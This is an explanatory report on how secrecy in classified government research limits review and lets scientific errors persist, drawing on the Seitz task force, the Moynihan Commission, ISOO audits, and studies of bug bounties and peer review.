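# The costs of secrecy to scientific quality and error correction in classified research

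## How classification works and how scientific errors get corrected

Classified research is scientific and technical work that a government keeps secret by law, usually because officials think an enemy could use it. In the United States it includes the design of nuclear weapons and much of the work on military aircraft, codes and sensors. Like all scientists, the people who do this work make mistakes. In open science, other specialists find many of the mistakes because anyone competent can read a published paper, repeat the experiment and object. Classification deliberately limits who can read the work. Since the 1940s, scientists, lawyers and some of the officials who run the secrecy system have argued that having so few readers lets errors survive. Others, including some scientists, have answered that certain knowledge is too dangerous to publish and that a well-chosen group of insiders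 can check its own work. The argument began with the atomic bomb and now extends to artificial intelligence, since a government that ran advanced AI development as a secret project would probably also classify research into whether the systems are safe.

### The American system

Presidents set most American secrecy rules by executive order. The current rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed. Obama acknowledged in the opening paragraph that "our Nation's progress depends on the free flow of information," and the order sets out how officials may restrict some of that information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the system and issued new appeal procedures under the order in August (ISOO, 2026).

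Officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the damage they would expect from a leak. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) defines information as Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

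In *Removing Knowledge* (2004), the historian of physics Peter Galison follows the Defense Department's handbook as a new classifier would. The classifier asks whether the government owns or controls the information, whether it belongs to a listed field such as weapons or cryptology, and how badly disclosure could damage national security, if at all. The classifier then finds out what other countries already know and estimates the "net national advantage" of keeping the information secret. None of these steps tests whether the information is true, so a faulty measurement is handled the same way as a sound one. The appeals panel described in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* likewise has the final word on whether information still needs protection, not on whether it is correct.

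*Original classification* is the first decision that a piece of information is secret. According to official figures that Galison collected, only 4,132 people had the power to make such decisions in 2001, and 999 of them could classify information as Top Secret. Everyone else does *derivative classification*, which means copying an earlier decision. An engineer who takes a number from a Secret report and puts it in a new memo must mark the memo Secret too, without reconsidering whether the number should be secret. Officials made 260,678 original decisions in 2001 and 32,760,209 derivative ones, or about 126 derivative decisions for each original one. By fiscal 2016 the counts were 39,240 and 55,206,368, or about 1,400 to one, according to Price (2017), a short notice in *National Archives* of that year's ISOO report.

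Agencies write classification guides to keep this copying consistent. ISOO examined nine of them in fiscal 2024 and found a deficiency in eight. Three either gave no specific reasons for classifying or left the decision to whoever was using the guide. In scientific work, copying can also spread errors, which better guides would not prevent, because the content moves with the classification mark. If the engineer's number was wrong in the Secret report, it is also wrong in the memo.

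A *clearance* is the government's finding that a person may be trusted with secrets up to a given level. Galison estimated that four million Americans held one in the early 2000s. Under the White House order, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a *need-to-know*, meaning that the person's own duties require the particular information requested. Whoever holds the document judges whether the person asking for it meets this test. Agencies may waive need-to-know for former presidents and vice presidents, some of their appointees, and historians. The waivers do not cover a cleared physicist who merely suspects that a colleague in the next building has made a mistake.

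Agencies put their most sensitive work in *compartments*, groups of secrets with their own access lists. Even people with the right clearance can't see the material unless they are on the list. One formal type is the special access program, which an agency head can set up when the ordinary controls for the information's classification level seem too weak to protect it.

Nuclear weapons data follow a separate rule. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 they are "born secret", meaning secret from the moment they exist, without any official deciding to classify them. Galison gives the example of a private person with no clearance who thinks of a new way to channel X-rays inside a hydrogen bomb and writes it down. Strictly, that person may not possess the page. Methods of separating isotopes are an exception and stay open until they show a reasonable potential for producing useful quantities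 of bomb material. The rule matters for error correction because it covers critics. An outsider who worked out from first principles that a weapons calculation was wrong would create a secret document by writing down the correct version.

Classifiers also distinguish between two kinds of secret, which Galison calls subjective and objective. The fact that two tanks in a unit have broken down is a subjective secret. It is short, easy to understand and worthless in a week. The theory of how neutrons spread through uranium is an objective secret. It takes volumes to write out, only specialists can follow it, and it stays true. Most scientific secrets are objective, so officials have reason to protect them for decades, and any mistakes in them can stay in use for just as long.

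### Five steps from a mistake to its correction

In *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, part of a manual for people who classify documents at the Department of Energy and its contractors, Arvin Quist quoted two accounts of how science corrects its errors. In 1965 a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science wrote that every study "inevitably contains some errors and omissions", and that science removes them through disclosure followed by widespread checking and criticism. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson wrote that free communication exposes new findings to scrutiny by others, so that they are "verified or debunked".

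Both accounts condense a sequence of steps. A competent person has to see the work, someone has to check or repeat it, and whoever finds a problem has to raise it. The objection then has to reach someone who can act on it, and the correction has to reach everyone who relies on the result. If any step fails, at least some people keep using the mistake. The table lists each step with the features of classification that obstruct it.

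| Step | Main obstacle | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A competent person sees the work | Clearance, need-to-know | Few readers, and the best expert may not be one of them |
| Someone checks or repeats it | Need-to-know | A checker may get the conclusion without the data behind it |
| The checker raises an objection | No open publication | The people able to object often belong to the project |
| The objection reaches someone who can act | Compartments | The person who could act may be on a different access list |
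| The correction reaches every user | Derivative classification, the born-secret rule | The correction is as secret as the original, while the error has spread through copies |

Physicists went through the early part of this sequence very quickly in the spring of 1939, before they began to withhold their results. They were trying to find out how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, because a chain reaction needs more than one. According to Quist, Enrico Fermi's group in New York had an estimate of two by mid-March, and in April Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris reported 3.5 and two Soviet physicists found between two and four. Anyone who read all three results could see that each number was rough, but that the groups agreed on the main point, that a chain reaction was possible.

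Fission research then went secret, and Quist's next example shows the sequence failing. German scientists measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got it wrong, so they stopped seriously considering graphite, a form of carbon, as the material that slows neutrons inside a reactor. Galison adds that they spent the war struggling with heavy water instead. American scientists had the right value and kept it out of the journals. Quist reasonably counts this as a success for secrecy, which kept a correction from competent scientists who needed it. The Americans intended this effect on Germany, but need-to-know rules and compartments can unintentionally keep corrections from a government's own scientists.

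Classification first hinders error correction by limiting who reads the work. Quist pointed out that publication puts a paper in front of every specialist in the world, whereas a classified report goes to a small number of people, "none of whom" may have the expertise to review it strictly. Readers who do have that expertise tend to be close to the work. A 1972 *Harvard Law Review* article that Quist quoted argued that the only people with any expertise on a complex new weapons system are often those with a vested interest in it, so Congress may have no choice but to accept what they tell it.

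Even scientists with clearances can have trouble getting an objection to the people who need to hear it. Open laboratories rely heavily on conversation. Studies from the 1960s found that a few well-connected people in each laboratory, whom the researchers called "gatekeepers", bring in news from outside and pass it on to colleagues. A 1973 study of classified work found no gatekeepers, and information moved mostly through written secret reports. Quist suspected that need-to-know was the reason, because it can stop a scientist from discussing a problem fully with a colleague in another group who holds an equal clearance. Reports are a poor substitute for conversation in raising objections, because they record what a group concluded and rarely include the doubts that someone might mention informally.

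According to Galison, a document takes the highest classification of the documents it cites. A memo that points out an error in a Top Secret report therefore becomes Top Secret itself, and can go only to people who were eligible to read the original. But the wrong number may already have spread to documents at other levels and in other compartments, and some of their readers will not be allowed to see the memo. In open science, readers can also miss a correction notice, but anyone who looks for it can find it.

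### Three costs that writers run together

Complaints about secrecy tend to come in one long list. Quist's is typical, and it mixes three different kinds of cost. It includes slower progress in the classified field and in neighboring ones, less exchange of information, weaker motivation, inadequate peer review and trouble recruiting good scientists.

Secrecy can harm research in three ways. It can slow progress, because groups that cannot read each other's results repeat the work and miss useful ideas. It can lower the quality of new work, because researchers receive less criticism or grow used to receiving less, or because the most capable people go elsewhere. It can also leave old errors uncorrected in documents that people continue to use. A program can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a program that progresses quickly may rely on a bad measurement that nobody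 has checked for twenty years. Governments can partly make up for slow progress with more money and staff, but these do much less to correct errors that nobody has noticed.

This report is about scientific quality and uncorrected errors, but much of the classic case against secrecy was about speed. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, argued in 1945 that the country would be better able to overcome future enemies if knowledge spread than if the government went on restricting it. In the same year the physicist Louis Ridenour contrasted "security by achievement" with "security by concealment". The physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner objected in 1956 that it would be very hard to stay ahead of a rival who learned everything Americans knew and gave nothing back. These arguments are about which country makes discoveries first, so they give little help to someone deciding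 whether to believe a secret report.

Critics of secrecy were already making the claim about reliability by 1950. That year Walter Gellhorn, a law professor at Columbia University, published *Security, Loyalty, and Science* after two years of research and interviews with scientists, administrators and defense officials. In its chapter "The Balance Sheet of Secrecy," he listed the loss of criticism among the costs. In November, John Manley, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, made a similar complaint in *Secret Science*. Manley wrote that free criticism had been a vital part of scientific tradition, and that large parts of physics, chemistry, medicine and other fields were now advancing under legally imposed secrecy. Twenty years later, a Defense Science Board task force under Seitz, the physicist who had warned against one-sided openness, told the Pentagon in its *Memorandum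 for the Secretary of Defense* that classifiers did not adequately weigh the costs of secrecy.

Quist wrote in the 2002 revision of the manual for classifiers that errors from inadequate peer review may be "some of the most expensive consequences" of classifying scientific work. Citing Gellhorn, Quist added that people who never face first-rate outside review may gradually let their standards slip. The chapter also quotes W. P. Raney, who said in 1977 that highly classified programs at the edge of science, rushing to put new results to use, "stand a very high chance of going wrong".

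This testimony deserves some weight. Several of these people worked inside the system, and Quist was writing for the people who run it, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate its faults. But scientists like to publish, so their belief that publication is good for everyone also serves their own interests. The larger weakness is that nearly all of the testimony is expert judgment. Quist wrote only that there "may be" more errors in classified reports, and did not compare error counts in secret and open work. The 1973 study measured how information moved, not whether it was correct.

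Secrecy also had different results in Quist's own cases. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy chose a system for aiming its guns, keeping both the candidates and the selection secret. It picked the inferior system and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was also highly compartmented, but its results were excellent. According to Quist, this was because the project had hired most of the top nuclear physicists and chemists in the United States, along with others from Britain, Canada and occupied Europe, so the people best able to find mistakes were already inside. If that is right, secrecy should do the most damage where the experts are outside or where compartments keep the insiders apart. Testing this mostly requires audits, case histories and measurements rather than more testimony.

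## How much is classified without need

Unnecessary classification keeps outside readers from catching errors and adds no security. Officials and critics have estimated that anywhere from about 1 percent to about 90 percent of classified documents did not need to be classified. Much of the gap arises because they asked different questions, and only a few of them looked at a sample of documents before answering.

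### The Seitz task force

The best-known high estimate covers only scientific and technical information. In July 1970, a task force on secrecy from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, told the Secretary of Defense that the Pentagon could profitably cut the volume of classified technical information "by perhaps as much as 90 percent". Frederick Seitz led the task force, and its nine members included Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb. They consulted Eugene Wigner, who had joined Seitz in arguing against one-sided openness in 1956, and Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of the navy's nuclear reactors.

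The task force did not sample documents. Its members relied on their own experience and on talks with officials, and studied a few cases to see how classifiers worked. They said they had too little time and staff to do more. The 90 percent figure is therefore a rounded estimate by people who knew the field very well.

Taken at face value, the estimate implies that nine technical results lose open review for each one that needs protection. But "perhaps as much as" makes nine to one an upper limit. The members meant to reach the cut both by classifying less and by keeping information classified for a shorter time. Classifying less would open results to critics from the start, while shorter terms would only open them sooner.

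Shorter terms could account for much of the 90 percent cut. The task force described a common schedule in which Top Secret technical information fell to Secret after three years, fell to Confidential after another three, and became public six years later, for a total of twelve years. Its members wanted limits of one to five years. If officials classify a steady amount each year, the stock of secrets equals that amount multiplied by the years each item stays classified. Cutting the term from twelve years to five would therefore shrink the stock by 58 percent even if officials classified just as much, and cutting it to one year would shrink it by 92 percent. With a five-year limit, officials could reach 90 percent only by also classifying about a quarter as much as before. So the 90 percent figure is consistent with three-quarters of technical secrets being needless from the start, or with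 nearly all of them deserving a year of protection. The task force did not say how much of the cut would come from shorter terms and how much from classifying less.

The members wanted short limits because they thought secrets leak or lose their value quickly. They guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and they advised against counting on more than one year of secrecy for anything vital. The Soviet Union had learned about the wartime bomb project despite heavy secrecy, and neither Britain nor China took long to build hydrogen weapons. The members also suspected that classification sometimes keeps information from friends more effectively than from enemies. If they were right, then for most of the time a result stays classified under a twelve-year limit, a determined rival's specialists can learn it and most American specialists cannot.

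The task force also proposed that basic research and most early development be open, and noted that the Pentagon already left nearly all basic research unclassified. It thought classification made most sense close to the "blueprint" stage, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques of the kind that companies keep as trade secrets. Once the armed forces had deployed a system, officials could relax the secrecy, because by then many people would know about it.

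This line would expose most new scientific claims to outside critics. It would help less with mistakes that show up late, such as a flaw found only when engineers test a finished weapon. The task force thought it essential to restrict information about major weaknesses in working systems, especially before they were repaired. It added that the restrictions must not keep people from recognizing or fixing a weakness, but did not explain how an agency could ensure this.

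The members were more critical of special access programs. They investigated one, Eighth Card, and concluded that the Pentagon should never have made it a special access program. They thought such limits had been workable in the Second World War, when most of the best scientists did secret work full time, but had become very hard to justify once many competent people had only loose ties to military research. They reported that laboratories doing highly classified work were having more and more trouble recruiting the most capable people. One member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within ten years, and the group listed isolation and limited accountability to scientific peers among the causes of decline. They gave no measurements to support this, and because the prediction is about the quality of new work, it is little evidence of how long old mistakes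 lasted.

Some members favored complete openness, even if other countries did not reciprocate. The group thought more might be gained than lost that way, but agreed that neither Congress nor the public would accept it. It asked instead for a written justification and a time limit each time someone classified a document, and for a review of all existing classified material within about two years.

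### The Moynihan Commission

In 1994 Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy to propose ways of reducing the volume of secrets and protecting the remaining ones better. Most people call it the Moynihan Commission, after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York. In *Protecting Secrets and Reducing Secrecy*, the opening chapter of the 1997 report, the members noted that theirs was the first body in four decades to examine government secrecy on Congress's orders, and that no earlier review, including Seitz's, had led to significant changes in the basic structure of the system.

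The Moynihan Commission concluded that the classification system neither protected nor released information particularly well. Its evidence came from official statistics, interviews, questionnaires and staff visits to agencies, not from an audit of a representative sample of documents. *Rethinking Classification*, the second chapter of its report, describes some strange cases found on those visits. An intelligence agency had classified a memo about a family visiting day because the person who signed it worked under cover. The memo would have been unclassified without the name. Another agency classified the whole agenda of a commission meeting because of one word. When the staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, they got answers such as "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

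These cases show how little it can take for a whole document to be classified. The commission found a similar habit in weapons programs, where officials had classified logistics and administrative support along with the weapons, even when disclosure was unlikely to do damage. Readers outside a program could then lose access to material unrelated to the weapon's secrets.

Official counts do not establish how often information is classified without need. Agencies reported more than 3.5 million acts of classification in 1995, the fewest since ISOO began counting in 1979. But they projected these totals from samples taken at different times and over different periods, and a single act could cover a one-page memo or a document of several hundred pages. The rise to 55 million acts by fiscal 2016 does not mean that the government had fifteen times as many secrets, since nearly all of those acts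 were derivative.

In 1995 officials made 21,871 original Top Secret decisions and 374,244 derivative ones. In his *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan asked whether there could really have been some 400,000 new secrets that year whose disclosure would cause "exceptionally grave damage". It is fair to question whether so many decisions warranted the Top Secret level, but his figure overstates the number of new secrets because most of the decisions were derivative.

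Much of the needlessly classified material was old. The *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* reported that over 1.5 billion government pages were more than 25 years old and still classified. It said that some remained sensitive but others no longer served a purpose, and that agencies had few incentives to release them. Outside specialists had therefore been unable to find or correct any mistakes in the scientific reports among these pages for at least 25 years.

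The commission also collected the best cost figures it could find. Government agencies reported spending about $2.7 billion in fiscal 1995 to protect classified information, not counting the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which kept its figure secret. Industry spent more than $2.9 billion, by an estimate based on 23 companies, for a total of over $5.6 billion. The industry figures are weak. An aerospace trade group had estimated $13.8 billion in 1989 by projecting from 14 large firms.

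The surveys covered security costs and could not include the cost of a failed project or a bad measurement that an outside reader would have caught. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy called such intangible costs difficult, if not impossible, to measure precisely, but insisted that any serious evaluation of the system take them into account.

The commission had a clear view on science but little new evidence. It wrote that secrecy can undermine judgment by limiting "the opportunity for input, review, and criticism", and that this lets groups avoid scrutiny of long-held beliefs. On science, it quoted Seitz's report. In the foreword, Moynihan described openness as the great discovery of Western science, because publishing a finding exposed it to rejection or modification. He also quoted the Wright Commission, the 1957 review that Congress had ordered, which warned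 that overclassification "retards scientific and technological progress". That warning concerned the speed of progress. Three generations of reviewers repeated the concern about science, but the later ones were partly citing the earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The commission's main recommendation was a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for protection. Under its draft, secrets would have lasted no more than ten years unless an agency recertified them, and no more than thirty unless release would cause demonstrable harm. The commission also wanted a center to coordinate declassification and a single independent office that could demand that agencies follow the rules.

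Members of Congress on the commission introduced a bill in both houses that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, would have given classification a basis in statute. Congress did not pass it, and classification still rests mainly on executive orders. Obama's 2009 order did create a declassification center at the National Archives. But Tom Blanton, who directs the National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents, told Congress in 2016 that most of the recommendations had never been carried out. One early effect was the release of the VENONA files, decoded Soviet messages about espionage from the 1940s, which Moynihan credited the commission with encouraging.

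### Why the estimates run from 1 to 90 percent

The Moynihan Commission collected competing estimates of overclassification and named their sources in its notes. The table lists them with Seitz's estimate. The last column converts each share to the number of needless secrets for every 100 that need protection.

| Who estimated | Basis | Needless share | Needless secrets per 100 needed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
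| ISOO, 1992 | Review of nearly 11,000 documents | 1.5%, plus 1.7% questionable | about 2 |
| ISOO's director, 1996 | Judgment | 5 to 10% "at most" | 5 to 11 |
| Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | Proposal for narrower rules | "roughly nine-tenths" | about 900 |
| Rodney McDaniel, a former National Security Council official | Judgment | 90% | 900 |
| Seitz task force, 1970 | Judgment, technical information only | up to 90% | up to 900 |

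The reviewers who found few needless secrets were checking documents against the rules, which set a loose test of expected damage that many documents meet. The House staff proposed different rules, under which about nine-tenths of existing secrets would no longer qualify. McDaniel, who had been the council's executive secretary, judged that only a tenth of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets". Seitz's group weighed the country's gains from secrecy against its losses. A document can meet the existing rules and still fail all these stricter tests, so the 1992 review and the 90 percent estimates could both be right.

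The insiders' figure also had a weakness, since ISOO supervised the system and a low error rate reflected well on both the agencies and the office. The Pentagon's inspector general likewise concluded in 1995 that the department's classification process was "fundamentally sound". The high figures came mostly from people who wanted reform, and none was based on a count.

Blanton told Congress that the commission gave McDaniel's estimate far more credence than the insiders'. The commission was more cautious in the chapter itself, where it listed the figures together, said there was little agreement, and wrote that trying to be precise might be futile and would probably not help anyone understand the causes. It still concluded that officials classified more than national security required.

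Which estimate is right matters a great deal for error correction, but even the low ones imply many needless secrets. If 1.5 percent of the 3.5 million acts of classification in 1995 were needless, that is about 52,000, and at 10 percent it is 350,000. Only a fraction of these would have concerned science, and nobody counted how many did.

Senator John Kerry gave the commission's founders another reason to doubt the low estimates. He said in 1993 that a Senate committee he had served on, which dealt with prisoners of war and missing soldiers, had examined thousands of documents, and that no more than a couple of hundred pages still had any importance as secrets. This too was a recollection, and it concerned old files. It supports the view that officials keep information secret too long, regardless of how much of it deserved protection at first.

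### The 2006 audit of withdrawn records

The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) provided a more systematic test. Since 1999, agencies had been withdrawing historical records from the open shelves of the National Archives when they thought the records had been released by mistake. Matthew Aid, a researcher who used the archives, complained in December 2005 and sent in 15 examples. The head of the archives asked the office to investigate, and its auditors identified ten separate efforts that had removed at least 25,315 records from public access.

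The auditors sampled 1,353 withdrawn records and compared each with the standard for continued classification. They judged that 64 percent clearly met it, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. The results varied greatly between withdrawal efforts.

| Effort | Records withdrawn | Records sampled | Clearly justified | Questionable | Clearly unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
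| Air Force | at least 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| National Archives, Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, Internet collection | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 24 percent counted as clearly unjustified includes all 134 of the emergency agency's records, a tenth of the sample. The auditors counted these as unjustified because the rules then banned reclassifying released information, but acknowledged that the contents might have met the classification standard. The auditors also sampled the small efforts much more heavily than the Air Force's, which accounted for most of the withdrawals. Weighting each effort by the number of records it withdrew gives about 71 percent clearly justified, 17 percent questionable and 12 percent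 clearly unjustified. The clearly unjustified share is half that in the sample, but the questionable share is higher.

Other findings suggest that even the "justified" category was too broad. About 45 percent of the records that qualified in the CIA's Internet collection did so only because a CIA official's name appeared on the distribution list. Nearly all of these records were withdrawn because of one of two names, one of which the agency had already declassified. As with the family-day memo, the auditors counted a whole document as properly secret because of a detail that an editor could have removed.

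The most troubling discovery was that the CIA had deliberately withdrawn many entirely unclassified records from the State Department files so that nobody could tell which of the missing records contained the real secrets. In its first pass through those files, the CIA had proposed to classify less than 1 percent of the withdrawn records in full and to release 32 percent in full. It then withheld all of them, along with an equally large group of unclassified records. J. William Leonard, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), wrote in the *ISOO Director's Message* (2006) that even members of the audit team had faced the "impossible task" of telling the classified records from the unclassified ones.

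Leonard wrote that trained classifiers with the latest guides at hand "got it clearly right only 64% of the time", and he took this as a sign of problems across the whole system. The sample can't support so broad a conclusion, because the records were mostly old, some from the late 1940s, and agencies had singled them out for withdrawal after their release. A random sample of current secrets might give a better or worse result. The audit is better evidence that classifiers made serious mistakes in both directions, since most of the withdrawn records did contain information that met the standard for secrecy and should not have been on the shelves.

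The auditors also found that agencies made more unjustified withdrawals when protecting another agency's information than when protecting their own. Someone who does not know why a fact is sensitive tends to keep it secret to be safe. This is common in technical programs, where an engineer who copies a number from another group's report may not know whether it still needs protection.

### Why officials classify too much

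Pentagon reviewers had identified the main incentive to overclassify by 1956. According to the Moynihan Commission's *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, a Defense Department committee under Charles Coolidge reported that year that overclassification had reached "serious proportions" and blamed vague standards and the failure to punish it. Two years later, a House subcommittee under John Moss pointed out that the Pentagon punished people who classified too little but not those who classified too much.

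Even a diligent, honest engineer has reason to classify too much. Suppose the engineer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that releasing a test report would help an enemy. If the engineer leaves it unclassified and the enemy benefits, the engineer may face discipline. If the engineer marks it Secret without need, almost certainly nobody will notice, because the people who could have used the report will never know it exists. Marking it is therefore safer for the engineer even when it is worse for the country.

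Anonymity made the imbalance worse. The Moynihan Commission found in 1997 that almost anyone with a clearance, about three million people, could classify derivatively, and that most agencies did not require them to put their names on the decision. Most of these people had little or no training, and some did not realize that they were classifying anything. Original classifiers had to give a reason, but citing a category was enough. Some officials admitted that they had classified information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to protect it if it was sensitive but unclassified.

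Officials also gain from secrecy. Moynihan compared the government to a market in which officials trade one secret for another, so an office gives something up when it releases what it knows. He added that people inside such a system easily disregard whatever is not secret. His example was a 1960 poll of a thousand Cubans that showed overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. The pollster's institute gave it to American agencies before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion the following year, and Moynihan thought it might have had more influence if someone had classified it. An author who wants senior officials to read a report therefore has a reason to classify it. Officials have also sometimes classified information to hide embarrassment.

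ISOO could report improper classification, but the agency concerned decided what to do about it. ISOO's director described the job as "overseeing agency oversight". By 1997 the office had issued only one formal report on abuse, and between 1994 and late 1996 it carried out no on-site reviews of the documents agencies were classifying.

Later efforts have mostly asked people to do better within the same incentives. After the 2006 audit, Leonard asked agency heads to sample their current secrets routinely, encourage staff to challenge doubtful markings, and consider appointing impartial officials solely to look for needless secrecy. These were requests, with a progress report due in 120 days. The problems persisted. In *Transforming Classification*, a presidential advisory board on declassification criticized practices that rested on "an outdated secrecy bias", and most of the classification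 guides that ISOO examined in fiscal 2024 were still deficient. The appeal procedures of August 2026 may help people who already know that a document exists, but not a specialist who has never heard of it.

Officials can also block outside readers without classifying anything. The Moynihan Commission counted at least 52 markings on unclassified information, such as "For Official Use Only", and found that virtually any agency employee could apply one. Staff sometimes mistook them for a fourth level of classification. The Information Security Oversight Office's 2006 audit, *Withdrawal of Records from Public Access at the National Archives*, noted in a footnote that agencies had also flagged numerous records for reasons other than classification, including some that contained unclassified technical data with military or space uses. Declassifying a result therefore does not always make it available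 to outside scientists.

The commission acknowledged that agencies had cut the number of original classifiers from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 in 1995, and the number of intelligence compartments from about 800 in the late 1980s to about 300. It also considered some secrecy indispensable, such as that protecting agents and negotiations. Officials who lean toward secrecy are sometimes right. The 64 percent of withdrawn records that met the standard for classification had been on the open shelves because earlier reviewers did not recognize what was sensitive in them.

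### Reviews that never tested the science

Reviewers in all these cases, like the classifiers they were checking, asked whether information was secret for a good reason or carried the right markings, but not whether it was true.

The audits also covered the most scientific secrets least. ISOO had no authority over nuclear weapons data, which fall under the Atomic Energy Acts, so the 2006 auditors left them out. The commission reported that these data accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the Energy Department's classification decisions, and that nobody independent of the department oversaw them. The department did review its own policies in the mid-1990s, with a panel that included leading nuclear scientists. That review again concerned what should be secret, and its draft report recommended opening a number of subjects.

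The number of needless secrets is not enough to estimate their cost to science. Suppose officials needlessly classify 1,000 technical results, 10 percent of them contain a serious error, and cleared colleagues find half of the errors while open review would have found four-fifths. Then 50 errors survive instead of 20, and needless secrecy is responsible for 30 of them. The audits help estimate, very roughly, how many results are needlessly classified, but not the error rate or the two detection rates. If cleared colleagues were as good at finding mistakes as outsiders, no extra errors would survive.

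An auditor could begin to estimate how many errors classified programs miss by having outside specialists check a random sample of newly declassified technical reports. ISOO, the Moynihan Commission and the Seitz task force all had access to classified material, but none of them tried this.

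## What happens to errors when few people may review the work

Quist worried about how few people review secret reports. How justified that worry is depends on how hard the errors are to spot and how alike the reviewers are.

### Numbers and variety

Suppose n people check a report that contains a flaw. Each notices it with probability p, and none of them influences the others. One reviewer misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that someone finds it is:

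1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each reviewer independently has a 5 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. Ten reviewers would then find it 40 percent of the time, and sixty would find it 95 percent of the time. If ten people reviewed a secret project and sixty reviewed a published paper, the flaw would go unnoticed about thirteen times as often in the secret project.

The result changes if the insiders read more carefully. A cleared reviewer may spend months on a design that an outsider skims in an afternoon. Ten reviewers who each have a 26 percent chance of noticing a flaw are about as likely to catch it as sixty who each have a 5 percent chance. That is a large difference in individual detection rates, but a project that pays people to look for flaws in its own work might achieve it.

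Reviewers can't find a flaw they lack the background to see, however careful they are. Suppose only members of one specialty can see it, that 2 percent of the field belong to that specialty, and that each of them finds the flaw half the time. A reviewer picked at random then has a 1 percent chance of finding it. Twenty such reviewers find it 18 percent of the time, and it takes 300 to reach 95 percent. Most of the failures in groups of twenty occur because the group has no specialist, which happens 67 percent of the time, and more time would not help such a group find the flaw.

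But a manager who knew which specialty the problem called for could hire five people from it, who would find the flaw 97 percent of the time, more often than 300 people picked at random. Closed review can therefore work very well against the kinds of error managers expect, while publication is most useful when nobody knows in advance who the right reader is.

*Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel*, from Secrecy News, gives a small example. The Open Source Center, an American intelligence office that worked from public material, had circulated a report on Bolivia's Muslims within the government without approving it for public release. The report listed one association as Shia. Secrecy News, a newsletter critical of government secrecy, obtained and published the report, and a representative of the association wrote from La Paz to say that its members were Sunni. An official choosing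 reviewers for the report would probably not have thought to ask him.

The formula also holds only if reviewers miss flaws independently, and people with the same teachers, methods and employer tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the whole group shares a blind spot that hides 30 percent of flaws, while each reviewer's average chance of finding a flaw stays at 5 percent. Ten reviewers then find 37 percent of flaws instead of 40. Sixty find 69 percent instead of 95, and no number of them can find more than 70. A secret laboratory can't fix this by clearing more people with the same training, and one that already has trouble recruiting may have little choice about whom it clears. Researchers in open fields share blind spots too, but people from other fields can join them more easily.

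### Bug hunters

Companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws in their software have run something close to a test of this model. In these "bug bounty" programs, many people search the same product, and the company records who found what. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 35 public programs on HackerOne, a website that runs them for many organizations. The title refers to a saying by the programmer Eric Raymond about open-source software.

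Maillart and colleagues found that the number of bugs discovered in a bug bounty program grew as the number of searchers raised to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many searchers had slightly more than twice as many discoveries. Individual searchers quickly ran out of bugs they could find. In any one program, a searcher's tenth bug was about seventy times rarer than a first bug. Maillart and colleagues explained this with an earlier theory of software testing, in which each person tries the software in a slightly different way and so exposes bugs that nobody else would. Once searchers have found the bugs their own skills and habits can reveal, they do better to move to another program, and the company does better to find someone new.

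Maillart and colleagues therefore advised companies to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping the searchers who had already done well. They criticized Uber for using its program to choose people to hire, which treated searchers as interchangeable when the data suggested that they complement one another. They also noted that private programs, where the company chooses whom to invite, pay for the selection and end up with a smaller pool. A secret project that relies on the same cleared reviewers for a decade is an extreme version of a private program.

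The exponent of 1.10 doesn't fit the detection formula. If a product has a fixed number of bugs, each extra searcher should find fewer new ones than the last, and the total should level off. The most likely reasons for the mismatch are that live software keeps acquiring new bugs, and that searchers weren't assigned to programs at random, so products with many bugs or large rewards attracted more of them. The finding that individual searchers find fewer new bugs over time is better evidence that variety among searchers helps, because it doesn't depend on comparing one company's program with another's.

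Outsiders also lose interest. Discoveries fell steadily after a program's launch, and each new program drew searchers away from the old ones. Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will study it. Bellini et al. (2026) describe Ballet, a Chinese cipher whose designers published the full specification only in Chinese. Cryptographers elsewhere paid it little attention, and Bellini et al. were the first to publish conventional key-recovery attacks on it. For years the number of outside reviewers, n in the formula, was close to zero although the design was public.

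### Planted errors

Experimenters can measure p more directly at journals, by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, did this with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They planted nine major and five minor errors in the methods of each of three papers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers, either in person or with a self-taught package, helped only slightly.

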